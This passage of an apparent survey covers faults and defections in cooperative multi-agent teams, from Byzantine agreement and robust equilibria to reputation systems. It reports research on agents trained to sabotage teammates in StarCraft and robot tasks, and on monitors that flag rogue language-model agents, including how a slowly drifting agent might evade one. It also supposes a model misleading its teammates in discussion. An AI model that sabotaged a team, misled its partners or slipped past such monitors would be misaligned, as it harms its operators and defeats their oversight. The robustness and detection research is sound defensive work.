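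Stronger assumptions can produce more useful limits. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) derives limits for teams whose environment depends linearly on the members' capabilities, including limits on how much the best achievable return changes when an agent joins or leaves. But the best achievable return assumes the team has found a new optimal joint policy, and teammates that still follow their old policies may get far less.

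### When members change separately

So far only one agent has changed. But operators often improve several agents at once, and they may design each improvement as if the other agents will stay the same.

Suppose two robots share a reward and meet at a junction. The team earns 1 if both wait, 10 if only one goes, and −10 if both go and collide. Both robots initially wait. One engineer tests an update that makes the first robot go and finds that it raises the reward from 1 to 10. Another engineer finds the same for an update to the second robot. Both results are correct, but when the engineers install both updates, the robots collide.

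*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies a more elaborate version of this problem. A traffic controller, for example, might need to keep queues short at rush hour and speeds high at night. Developers can store a library of policies, each with a prediction of the queues, speeds and other results it would produce, instead of training a new policy for each goal. When the goal changes, the controller weights these results by their current importance and picks the action with the highest predicted value.

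For a single agent, this method guarantees that the combined policy is never worse than the best policy in the library, as long as the predictions are accurate. Several researchers have applied the method to teams by letting each agent recombine its own policies independently, but Zhao and Li prove that the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

Their counterexample has two agents and two stages. At each stage, each agent chooses an action, here called X or Y, and receives its own reward. The team's score is the sum of all the rewards. The rewards in the second stage depend on whether the agents chose the same action in the first.

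| | Agent 1: X | Agent 1: Y | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 33 | 48 | 56 | 94 |
| Second stage, after the same action | 36 | 60 | 119 | 84 |
| Second stage, after different actions | 101 | 27 | 59 | 34 |

In the best stored policy, agent 1 starts with X and agent 2 with Y, and then both choose X. The team scores 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287.

Agent 2 now searches its own library for a better option. If it starts with Y as before, it expects 94 + 59 = 153. If it starts with X while agent 1 also chooses X, it expects 56 + 119 = 175, so it switches. Agent 1 still expects agent 2 to start with Y, so it keeps choosing X and expects 33 + 101 = 134. Because both chose X, agent 1 can earn at most 60 in the second stage instead of 101. Agent 2 gains 22 points, agent 1 loses 41, and the team's score falls to 268.

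Zhao and Li describe this result as worse than every policy in the library. But their library also contains a policy worth 213, so the example shows only that the team does worse than it would with the best policy. Their description becomes correct if we remove the weaker policy, because both agents still make the same choices and the team does worse than it would with the only policy left.

The team does badly because each agent considers only its own part of the score. The researchers blame agent 1's outdated prediction about its partner, but a correct prediction would have lowered the team's score further. If agent 1 had known that agent 2 would start with X, it would have chosen Y, because 48 + 101 is more than 33 + 60, and the team would have scored 48 + 56 + 101 + 59 = 264. If both agents chose by the team's total, they would score 321, the best possible result.

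In the terms used here, the example is therefore closer to a general-sum game than to a cooperative one. But a shared reward isn't enough to prevent failure either. In the junction example, both robots valued their actions by the team's reward, and their separate changes still left the team worse off.

The safe alternative is for the whole team to switch policies together. Zhao and Li prove that a team never does worse than its best stored joint policy if, in each state, all its members follow the stored joint policy with the highest value in that state. Each agent's partners then act as its predictions assumed. However, the team can only use combinations of actions it has already learned together, so this method doesn't work well when agents need to pursue different goals.

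Zhao and Li compared both methods on a 5-by-5 grid, where two agents collected resources for 40 steps. When both agents headed for the same cell, one could be blocked and lose 2 points. The table shows the team's return when both agents preferred the same part of the grid.

| Chance that a conflict blocks an agent | Whole team switches together | Each agent recombines separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.5 | 38.8 |
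| 25% | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 31.3 | 21.0 |
| 75% | 31.2 | 13.7 |
| 100% | 31.2 | 7.1 |

Separate recombination was the better method when the agents couldn't block each other, because it could produce combinations that weren't in the library. It did much worse when blocking was possible, especially in larger teams. With five agents and a 100% chance of blocking, its return was −37.0, compared with 47.3 for switching together.

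Some of this decline comes from the design of the experiment. The stored predictions covered the resources but not the penalty for being blocked, so the agents could not predict how much a conflict would reduce their return. The same omission can make the "safe" method, in which the agents switch policies together, fail. When the researchers added a stored policy that sent both agents to the contested area, the team overrated it and switched to it together, and the return fell from 31.2 to 7.1. Zhao and Li call switching together unconditionally safe, but it is safe only if the stored predictions are accurate.

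Zhao and Li also tested both methods on a simulated Manhattan road network with 196 traffic signals. When all the signals had the same goal, the return was 1,993 for switching together and 2,009 for separate recombination. When the signals had different goals, the returns were 1,527 and 1,515, respectively. They don't claim that these small differences are meaningful. The collapse on the grid didn't recur in this more realistic test, even though traffic backing up from one junction to the next makes the signals affect each other.

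A third method did better than both. Zhao and Li trained a coordinating component in advance to choose a stored policy for each signal while taking its neighbours into account. It returned 2,165 with the same goals and 1,650 with different ones. On the grid, it came close to the better of the two simple methods at every level of blocking. Operators may be able to combine old policies in new ways, provided that a component of the system has learned how the policies work together.

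### A better member, a worse team

An update that makes one member more accurate can also harm the team. Bansal and colleagues have studied this problem in teams where people learn when to trust an AI system's advice and when to check it.

For example, suppose a camera system sorts 1,000 parts into good and faulty ones, and a human inspector has the final say. The old version classifies 900 parts correctly, and its 100 mistakes are all on shiny parts. The inspector has noticed this, so she checks every shiny part herself and accepts the system's result for the rest. Together they classify all 1,000 correctly.

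The new version judges 950 parts correctly. It makes only 20 mistakes on shiny parts but 30 on dull ones. The inspector still checks the shiny parts and catches all 20 mistakes there, but she misses the other 30 because she still trusts the system on dull parts.

| | System alone | System with inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 100% |
| New version | 95% | 97% |

A developer who tests the system on its own would see its error rate halve. To predict the effect on the team, the developer also needs to count the parts that the old version judged correctly but the new one misjudges. There are 30 such parts out of 900, so the new version is about 97% *compatible* with the old one. An update could have the same accuracy and be fully compatible by only fixing half of the mistakes on shiny parts.

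The inspector could adapt, as agent 2 did in the climbing game, but only if she could find a pattern in the new mistakes. If they all involved parts from one supplier, she could start checking those. If they were scattered at random among the dull parts, she would have to check everything, and the system would no longer save her work.

### Language models that have never met

Language models often work in teams without having trained together, so they have no learned conventions to break and must predict what their partners will do.

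*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, once and without communicating. They earn the full reward if they both pick the same number from 2 to 10, or if they pick either of two combinations of low numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned that people like to meet in the middle, so it picked 6, halfway between 2 and 10. This was its *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for players to choose it without any agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 identified different focal points.

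Two copies of a model that always picks 6 would coordinate perfectly. If an operator replaced one copy with a model that considers 2 the obvious choice because it comes first, the team would lose almost all of its reward, even though neither choice is a mistake and two copies of the new model would also do well. A team made up of copies of one model may therefore look more robust than it is until the operator upgrades only some of them.

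Models may also differ in how willing they are to rely on each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations, using games that include two versions of the stag hunt, in which hunting stag is the cooperative choice.

| | Both hunt stag | Hunting stag alone | Hunting hare alone | Both hunt hare |
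|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Risky version | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. In the standard version, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), so stag is the better choice if p is above 2/3. In the risky version, p has to be above 3/4. If an upgrade lowered one model's rate of hunting stag from 80% to 70%, its partner should keep hunting stag in the standard version but switch to hare in the risky one, which would end their cooperation.

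### One faulty member in a team of models

A member can also start giving wrong answers, like the colleague in *Beyond Perfect Teammates* that reported on the wrong month. How much this matters depends on how the team combines its members' work.

Suppose five models each answer correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other, and then one starts to give wrong answers every time. To be cautious, we also assume that all wrong answers are the same, so they count together in a vote.

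| How the team works | All five normal | One always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each model builds on the previous one's work, and every step must be right | 59% | 0% |
| Vote: the majority of five separate answers wins | 99% | 95% |
| Manager: four models answer, and the fifth adopts the majority view or breaks a tie | 99% | 95% if a worker is wrong, 0% if the manager is |

The chain has no protection unless a later model corrects the error. The vote loses only about 4 percentage points. The team with a manager does just as well if its manager works properly, so an operator trying out a new model would do better to try it as a worker first.

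These figures depend on the models answering separately. Suppose they discuss the question before they vote, and the faulty model talks each of the others out of a correct answer 20% of the time. Each normal model then votes correctly only 72% of the time, and the team is right 69% of the time. The direct loss is about 4 percentage points, and the response effect adds another 26. So even in a team with a common goal, the others' reaction can cause most of the loss if they trust a member that is no longer reliable. A member trying to mislead the others could probably persuade them more often.

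Discussion also has benefits, since a normal model can correct another's mistake. A simple compromise is to record every model's answer before the discussion starts. If the majority answer then changes, the operator can check which model persuaded the others.

Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote is less useful than the table suggests. If all five always give the same answer, the vote is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single model. Different models are less likely to share mistakes, but they may also differ in which option they treat as the obvious one.

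## Random fault or worst case: how much damage one agent can do

In distributed computing, an agent that stops has a *crash fault*. An agent with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including whatever harms the others most. An agent can also act at random, which usually does more damage than stopping but less than sabotage.

Suppose both agents in the climbing game choose a and earn 11, and that c means doing nothing. If agent 1 switches to c, the team earns 0. If it picks among its three actions at random, the team averages −6.3, and if it picks the most harmful one, b, the team earns −30. In other tasks, stopping can do more damage than acting at random. For example, a robot that stops in a doorway may block it for longer than one that drives about at random.

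The word "Byzantine" comes from a puzzle about an army with traitors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a version in which a general wants to attack or retreat, and some of the soldiers, possibly including the general, are traitors. All the loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, it must be his.

A general and two soldiers, A and B, can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together and obey a loyal general if one of the three is a traitor and they can't sign their messages. Suppose A hears "attack" from the general, but B claims to have heard "retreat". A has to attack, in case the general is loyal and B is lying. But if the general is the traitor and told B to retreat, B retreats by the same reasoning, and the two loyal soldiers do opposite things. If a traitor could only fall silent, A and B could agree by passing on whatever they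 had heard. Without signatures, an army needs more than three times as many members as traitors to guarantee agreement. Halpern reverses this condition at one point.

### What a spare robot is worth

Suppose ten robots each have a 0.02 probability of failing during a shift, independently of the others. A task that needs all ten succeeds with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. If any nine are enough, we add the probability that exactly one fails, which is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%. The task then succeeds 98.4% of the time.

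The table shows how often a task that needs nine working robots succeeds. The calculation assumes that a failed robot does nothing. If it blocks the only aisle instead, the other nine can't do the job either.

| Robots on the floor | Failed robots only stop | Half of all failures block the aisle | Every failure blocks the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 81.7% |
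| 11 | 99.9% | 89.5% | 80.1% |

If half of all failures block the aisle, one spare robot helps but a second makes things slightly worse, because each extra robot could also fail and block the aisle. If every failure blocks the aisle, adding spares only makes things worse.

The calculation also assumes that the robots fail independently. If they all install an update that has a 2% chance of disabling the whole fleet, the task fails at least 2% of the time, no matter how many spares there are. And if an attacker controls one robot and uses it to block the aisle, the task fails however rare random faults are.

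### One bad unit out of five

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) were, as far as they knew, the first to test a cooperative team of learning agents in this way, in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their team was five units fighting an enemy team in the video game StarCraft II. The five had trained together with an algorithm called QMIX, and each then acted on its own observations. The researchers changed how one unit acted, kept the other four policies the same, and ran 500 games for each kind of change.

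| How the changed unit acts | Team's average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action that its own policy rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Manipulating only what the unit observed, instead of controlling it directly, had almost the same result. The reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and the team lost every game.

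Random actions caused 84% as much loss in reward as the trained policy did. So in this game it hardly matters whether a fault is random or malicious, since the team loses either way. The damage looks more extreme in the win rate than in the reward, because a losing team still earns some reward for damaging the enemy.

The trained unit was surprisingly passive. It left its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly defeated, and then went to get itself killed. Occasionally it drew some of its teammates away, but mostly it was absent, which left four units to fight a battle meant for five. Lin and colleagues didn't test a team that had trained with only four units, so we can't tell whether the loss exceeded what the fifth had contributed, as Phan's argument requires.

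*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the test with the same mix of five units, again disturbing only one unit's observations. Its method reduced the reward and the win rate more than several earlier attacks. But the team still used QMIX, which dates from 2018, so the result is evidence that attacks have improved and doesn't show how teams trained with newer methods would cope.

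### When it happens and what the agent does

An agent that misbehaves only some of the time can still do a lot of damage. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one of three StarCraft units for a quarter of the time steps. The team normally won 95.5% of its games. It won 32% when the researchers picked the steps at random, and 18% when they picked the steps where the unit's choice seemed to matter most.

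In a second set of runs, the researchers had no access to the agents' policies or rewards, and the team won 47.5% of its games with random timing and 13.5% with chosen timing. Timing made a difference in both sets, but the win rate with random timing rose from 32% in the first set to 47.5% in the second. Random timing needs little knowledge of the team, so losing that access should have changed the result little, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

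Choosing the timing made almost no difference in another game, where three agents had to spread out and cover three landmarks. They normally covered 1.61 on average. With one agent misbehaving in a quarter of the steps, they covered 1.31 whether the timing was random or chosen. But when the researchers trained the agent to disrupt its teammates' behaviour, again interfering in a quarter of the steps, the team covered only 1.01.

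When the changed agent misbehaved all the time, the team covered between 0.49 and 0.69 landmarks, depending on the method. Two thirds of the normal figure would be 1.07, so the two unchanged agents did worse than their share. In one episode, the changed agent moved away from a landmark just before a teammate arrived at one. The teammate then stood between two empty landmarks until the episode ended. Compared with the StarCraft results, this is better evidence that one agent can reduce a team's performance by more than its own contribution, although here too the right comparison would be with a pair trained without a third agent.

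### Leading teammates astray

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one agent to influence the others. The attack's name refers to a finding from social psychology that a minority can sometimes sway a majority. The hostile agent had no access to the other agents' policies and could affect their observations only through its own actions.

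The researchers tested this on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. With earlier methods, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. With the new method, one of the nine joined the hostile robot instead of the group. Over ten real-world runs per method, the new method kept the robots significantly further apart than any other.

Even so, eight of the ten robots gathered in the final positions that Li and colleagues show, so this test is weak evidence for their claim that one agent can mislead the majority. Their simulations are better evidence, since the method did the most damage in 10 of 12 tasks. Half of the tasks were StarCraft battles, and in the other half agents controlled the joints of one simulated body.

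In a battle of ten units against eleven, the hostile unit's teammates split into groups that reached the enemy at different times. They also fired at different targets instead of concentrating on one enemy at a time, as they normally would. Their policies hadn't changed, so this is a response effect, and it harmed the team even though all the other members still had the goal of winning. The researchers didn't measure how much of the total loss came from it.

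### Which agent it is

In these experiments, the researchers fixed in advance which agent would change. An attacker who can choose the agent might do more damage. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the same kind of disturbance on selected agents and on agents picked at random. Selecting the agents reduced performance by a further 11.5% on average in a foraging game, and by about a further 6% in a simulated warehouse and in StarCraft.

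Finding the most damaging group of agents is difficult in large teams. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight agents out of 64, too many to train a hostile policy for each. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead use records of normal operation to estimate how much the team would lose if particular agents failed. They tested two selection methods on simulated battles, taxi fleets and flocks, with between 50 and 400 agents. In 17 of 18 tasks, at least one of the two did more damage than random choice and four other selection methods.

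The table gives the team's reward in the battles after the chosen agents turned hostile.

| Team size | Hostile agents | Random choice | Better of the two new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 72 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 86 |

In the smaller team, the number of hostile agents mattered much more than which ones they were. Choosing eight carefully instead of at random lowered the team's score by 17 points, well within the spread of ±77 for random choices, whereas going from eight random agents to 16 lowered it by 201. In the larger team, choosing 18 agents carefully lowered the score by 226 points, almost half as much as doubling their number did.

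An agent's position largely determined its importance. In the battles, agents close to the enemy mattered more than those in the middle of the crowd, so picking the agents with the most others in view worked little better than chance. In the taxi fleet, the important taxis were near the centre, where most of the requests came from. The researchers also estimated how a single hostile agent would affect the rest. In a battle, it mainly hurt the agents in its own row, and in the taxi fleet, it mainly hurt the taxis whose way to the centre it blocked.

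These single-agent figures are predictions, but predictions of the same kind correlated closely with the results of training hostile agents (0.97 in the battles and 0.91 for the taxis). The other agents kept their policies fixed throughout, so we can't tell from these results how much a team could recover by adapting.

### Equilibria that allow for faulty members

A Nash equilibrium does not protect against any of this. For example, two robots that play grim trigger can be in equilibrium, yet a single jammed gripper ends their cooperation permanently.

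Halpern gives the example of a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each agent gets a payoff of 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, but a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

The risk of a mistake can also end cooperation before anyone makes one. Suppose each of the others leaves by mistake with probability 0.02. With ten people, staying is worth 2 × 0.98⁹, or 1.67, compared with 1 for leaving. With 36 people, staying is worth 0.99, so sensible bargainers all leave.

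Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, extended the idea of equilibrium to cover both groups that plot together and members whose goals are unknown. With the terms that Halpern uses for this work, a joint policy π is

- *k-resilient* if no group of up to k agents can change its policies so that any of its members does better, and
- *t-immune* if no agent outside a group of up to t agents does worse, whatever that group does.

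In symbols, t-immunity requires

Uⱼ(π′_T, π₋T) ≥ Uⱼ(π)

for every group T of at most t agents, all policies π′_T the group might adopt, and every agent j outside it. A joint policy that meets both conditions is *(k,t)-robust*. A Nash equilibrium is only (1,0)-robust, because it guards against one agent's greed and nobody's faults. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) uses a stricter version, in which the other agents must also have no reason to deviate while the faulty ones misbehave. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) adds a version for members that only crash.

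Immunity is a strict requirement. In a team with a shared reward, it means that no faulty member can lower the reward at all. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) relaxes this by allowing the others to lose up to some amount r. We can use the size of this loss to compare strategies for the pallet robots. With γ = 0.9, B's return is 30 if both robots always cooperate. The table shows how much of that return B loses, if it sticks to its strategy, from a single mistake by A and from the most harmful policy A could adopt.

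| Strategy | Loss from one mistake, if both play it | Loss from the worst possible partner |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 17.4 | 21.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6.3 | 21.0 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 1.2 | 21.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4.8 | 25.3 |

Contrition almost eliminates the damage from a mistake but does not reduce worst-case damage, so testing a strategy only with random faults would be a poor measure of its safety.

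Two robots that always defect are (1,1)-robust. Neither gains by switching to cooperation alone, and neither can hurt the other by switching, because defection is already the worst a partner can do. Immunity is therefore worth having only if the outcome it guarantees is good.

Good outcomes of this kind often don't exist, but a trusted mediator can make them possible in some games. In the army example, the general could tell the mediator his decision, and the mediator could pass it on to everyone. Halpern reports that n agents can replace a mediator by talking among themselves if n is greater than 3k + 3t, where k is the number of self-interested agents and t is the number of faulty ones. Ten agents could guard against one self-interested member and two faulty ones this way.

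Kfir Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) had earlier approached the problem as one of designing the rules of a game. Eliaz required each non-faulty player's strategy to remain a best response regardless of what the faulty players do or which players they are, as long as their number stays within a given limit. The designer can then predict what the non-faulty players will do without knowing who is faulty. Those players still have reason to follow the rules, but the faulty players may still lower their payoffs.

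*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the *price of malice*, which measures the damage instead. It is the selfish players' total loss in the worst equilibrium when some players are malicious, divided by their total loss in the worst equilibrium when none are. If self-interested robots lose 12 minutes per delivery to traffic, and 15 with a saboteur among them, the price of malice is 1.25.

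The price of malice can even be below 1. Moscibroda and colleagues studied computer owners deciding whether to pay for protection against a virus. Selfish owners buy too little because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. If they know that some neighbours are malicious, they may buy more, and everyone can end up better off. But this benefit depends on owners expecting malicious neighbours, and nobody expects a partial change.

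### Are worst cases too rare to matter?

When faults are accidental, the worst case is often very unlikely, because it requires the wrong agent to do the wrong thing at the wrong moment. Suppose a fleet has a random fault on one day in 50. Of every 100 faults, 99 reduce the day's output by a tenth, and one reduces it to zero by blocking the entrance. On average, the fleet loses 0.22% of its output to faults, and the blocked entrance accounts for less than a tenth of that loss.

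An attacker, however, would block the entrance every time. One successful attack every 500 days would reduce output by 0.2%, nearly as much as all the accidental faults combined, though attacks would be only a tenth as frequent. Such behaviour can also arise without an attacker. If an update reverses the sign of the reward, further training will steer the agent towards whatever hurts the team most.

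The objection also assumes that ordinary faults are mild, but in StarCraft one unit acting at random was enough to lose nearly every game. In a fleet with more slack, the gap between a random fault and the worst case should be wider, so the chance of an attack matters more. Operators can't count on outsiders knowing too little about their agents to find the worst case. When Liu and colleagues chose when to attack without access to the StarCraft team's policies, the team won 13.5% of its games, compared with 18% when they had access.

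## Telling a fault from a defection, and responding to it

Robot B finds one of A's pallets in the aisle. A's gripper may have slipped or broken for good, or A's owner may have installed a policy that dumps pallets to save trips. The pallet looks the same in all three cases, but B should overlook a slip, report a breakdown and stop cooperating with a defector.

### What a harmful act proves

Suppose an update to 10,000 robots has just turned 1% of them into permanent defectors. The rest still leave a pallet behind by mistake in 5% of rounds, independently each time. In the first round, all 100 defectors leave a pallet, and so do 495 of the other 9,900 robots. If B's partner leaves a pallet, the probability that it is a defector is therefore 100/595, or about 17%.

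By Bayes' rule, the probability after n harmful acts in a row is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ)

which is 80% after two and 99% after three. Only about 25 sound robots make a mistake in both of the first two rounds, and only about one does so in all three.

These figures depend heavily on the mistakes being independent, but a jammed gripper often stays jammed for a while. If each mistake has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next round, the probability of defection is only 29% after two harmful acts and 45% after three, and it takes seven to get above 90%.

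These figures also depend on the update being recent. If B has worked with A for a long time and A cooperated in the last round, A can only have turned since then. Suppose 1% of partners turn within 1,000 rounds, which is a chance of about one in 100,000 per round. Two harmful acts in a row then raise the probability that A has turned to only 0.4%, and it takes five in a row to reach 97%. If B gave up on every partner after two harmful acts in a row, it would wrongly give up on about 91% of sound partners within 1,000 rounds.

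Seeing more pallets in the aisle doesn't help B tell a breakdown from a deliberate defection, because both produce a pallet every time. If four out of five turned robots are broken, the odds of a breakdown stay at four to one however many pallets B sees there. B needs to see A in a situation where a broken robot and a deliberate defector would act differently. For example, a robot with a broken gripper will drop a pallet even right outside the store, but a deliberate defector has no reason to, because dumping it there saves no trip. An attacker could still imitate a broken gripper.

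### When to stop waiting

How sure B should be before it reacts depends on how many points it would lose from each mistake. With the usual rewards and γ = 0.9, B's return is 30 if it keeps cooperating with a sound partner and 14 if it starts defecting permanently, so B loses 16 points by wrongly giving up on A. Cooperating for one more round with a partner that has switched to defection loses B only 1 point, because it earns 0 instead of 1. The table uses the probabilities for a recent update and ignores later mistakes.

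| Harmful acts in a row | Probability that A has turned | Expected cost of giving up now | Expected cost of waiting a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 13.3 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.99 |

B should wait for the third pallet, even though A has probably turned by the second. In general, if B would lose c points by trusting a turned partner for one more round, B should stop trusting A once the probability that A has turned exceeds 16/(16 + c). If A could block the only entrance and make B lose more than about 80 points, B should react to the first harmful act.

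B can also react sooner if the reaction is easy to undo. Suppose B can stop work and call a mechanic, which loses 2 points if A is sound. After the second pallet, this is worth doing because the expected loss is 0.4 points from calling needlessly and 0.8 from waiting.

### Judging a partner by its record

If many firms share the floor, B may never meet A again and can judge A only by how it has treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) analyses this situation for a large population whose agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. Before each meeting, an agent sees a few of its partner's past actions, drawn at random. A small share of agents are *committed*, meaning they follow a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits them, much like robots with a faulty controller.

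An agent that punishes a partner for a past defection adds a defection to its own record. Suppose each agent sees two of its partner's past actions, and 1% of all actions are defections. About 2% of agents then see a defection and punish it. Those punishments lead about 4% of agents to see a defection and punish it, and so on. Heller and Mohlin prove that full cooperation can't be stable if all agents punish every defection they see.

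Ignoring single defections doesn't work either, because an agent could defect in 1% of its meetings and rarely be punished. A partner who sees two of its actions would see two defections only once in 10,000 times. In the stable arrangement, all normal agents cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defect against one whose sample shows two or more, but only some punish a single defection.

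In one of the researchers' examples, one agent in six is committed in this way. A partner with a single defection in its sample then has only a one-in-three chance of being committed, and otherwise it is a normal agent that was punishing another agent. We can work out from their figures that the normal agents as a group defect as many times as the committed ones.

This arrangement works only if agents gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. The pallet robots gain less, 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. A robot that defects only occasionally therefore gains most by defecting against partners with clean records, which is the opposite of punishing defectors. Heller and Mohlin prove that in such games, under a mild condition on the committed agents, the only stable outcome is for all normal agents to defect, however many past actions they see.

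More information doesn't necessarily help. If the record shows only that a meeting ended in conflict, agents can't tell the victim from the culprit. Even a record of what both sides did can't sustain full cooperation if a defector gains more than half of what its victim loses, as is true of the pallet robots, where the defector gains 2 points and the victim loses 3. However, a record that shows only how an agent treated partners that cooperated can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, provided that agents see at least two meetings. Justified retaliation then isn't recorded, much as it doesn't affect a robot's standing in contrite tit-for-tat.

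A firm that designs a reputation system for robots could use this result directly, by leaving out of a robot's record what it did to partners that defected. But the proofs apply to patient agents that choose their strategies for gain, so they don't establish whether, or how quickly, defection would spread among robots with fixed policies.

### Finding the agent responsible

In a team, the agents or their operator also have to work out which member has changed. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the first agent to look unstable may only be the one most sensitive to another agent's fault. Their method detects when an agent's choices have become unusually sensitive to small changes in what it observes, then works backwards through the agents that were influencing it most strongly.

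The method identified the true source of the failure in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, in simulations with three and five agents and in StarCraft battles. It assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, and it needs access to the agents' neural networks, which a firm would rarely have for another firm's robots.

Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looked for faulty traffic signals in simulated road networks with 25 and 100 junctions. The usual measure of such a detector is the probability that it rates a random faulty agent as more suspicious than a random working one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the signals by reward scored exactly 0.5 for every kind of fault. Murimi attributes this weakness to congestion, which spreads from a faulty signal to its neighbours. But a score of exactly 0.5 every time suggests that all the signals received the same reward, in which case the ranking could not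 have told them apart.

Murimi's own detector combines data on how each signal behaves and how it communicates. In the larger network, it averaged about 0.91 for signals stuck on one setting but only 0.57 for signals that received inverted traffic readings. A simple check for unusual readings did slightly better on signals with inverted readings, at 0.63. So an operator who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect needs several detectors.

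A detector with a very good score can still raise many false alarms. In one of the best cases, ten of the 100 signals were stuck and the detector scored 0.98. It flagged ten signals, of which on average 7.6 were faulty and 2.4 were sound. It was also given the number of faulty signals, which an operator wouldn't know.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses a similar approach for teams of language models. It compares each agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it works, with an average for normal agents. It updates this average as the team runs, so an undetected bad agent can pull the average towards itself. Keeping each update small reduces this risk, but an agent that drifts slowly enough might still go undetected.

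### Tolerate, compensate or exclude

A team tolerates a fault by carrying on as before. This works only if the team has enough slack to absorb the loss and the fault is brief or mild. The forgiving strategies for the pallet robots work this way, and they fail when the partner has defected permanently and keeps exploiting them.

The other agents can *compensate* for the faulty member by changing their own behavior. This requires policies that can adapt, and usually some idea of which agent is faulty. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), each agent continually estimates from its own observations which teammates are hostile, and its policy uses these estimates. Exact Bayesian updating would require knowing the teammates' policies, so a neural network approximates it.

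In a StarCraft battle of four units against three, one of the four turned hostile. With other methods, the hostile unit could lure two teammates out of the battle by walking away. In another case it advanced, and two damaged teammates retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them, which left a third exposed. With Li and colleagues' method, the other three units kept concentrating their fire, and a healthy one shielded the two weaker ones. The three did about as well against a worst-case opponent as agents that knew from the start who was hostile.

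The researchers assumed that only one agent is hostile and that it stays hostile throughout the episode. A teammate that turned hostile halfway through a battle would give the others less time to recognise it. Compensation can also hide a problem. If three robots take over a fourth one's deliveries, the total looks normal and nobody calls a mechanic, but the team has no spare capacity for the next fault. When agents' interests differ, compensation may reward the defector, as it did when four boats cut their catch to save the lake.

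A team can exclude an agent only if it knows which one is at fault, can keep it out, and can manage without it. Suppose four robots each deliver 10 parts an hour, and any robot that has defected will block the aisle and stop all deliveries. If the team keeps a suspected robot, it loses 40 parts an hour if that robot has defected, while removing the robot loses 10 either way. The team should therefore remove the robot if the probability that it has defected is above 25%. The probability passes that threshold after the second harmful act following the update, but not after the first.

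It would be different if the suspect were the only crane that loads the robots. Say a fault makes it drop every fifth part, so the team delivers 32 parts an hour instead of 40. Without the crane, the team would deliver none, so the operator should keep using it until a replacement arrives, even if it is certainly faulty.

Murimi tested a partial form of exclusion by cutting the communication links to suspected traffic signals. This did not meet the success criteria set in advance, and under one kind of fault it made traffic significantly worse. Cutting links would be expected to do some harm if the detector wrongly flags working signals, because their neighbours then lose useful information. It also leaves a faulty signal in control of its own junction.

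### Roll back or replace the whole team

If an update caused the change, the operator can *roll back*, or reinstall the old version. This requires a saved copy and only fixes problems in the software, so it won't correct a slipped camera. It can also come too late. In the climbing game, restoring one agent made things worse again because its partner had already adapted, and a grim-trigger partner never stops punishing what the faulty version did.

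Stored data can cause the same difficulty. A proposal for Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, would make all members write their messages in the oldest member's format during an upgrade. According to the proposal, this is enough for upgrades but doesn't allow downgrades. Presumably, once the last old member has gone, the others start using a newer format that the old version can't read. An operator should therefore test downgrades as well as upgrades.

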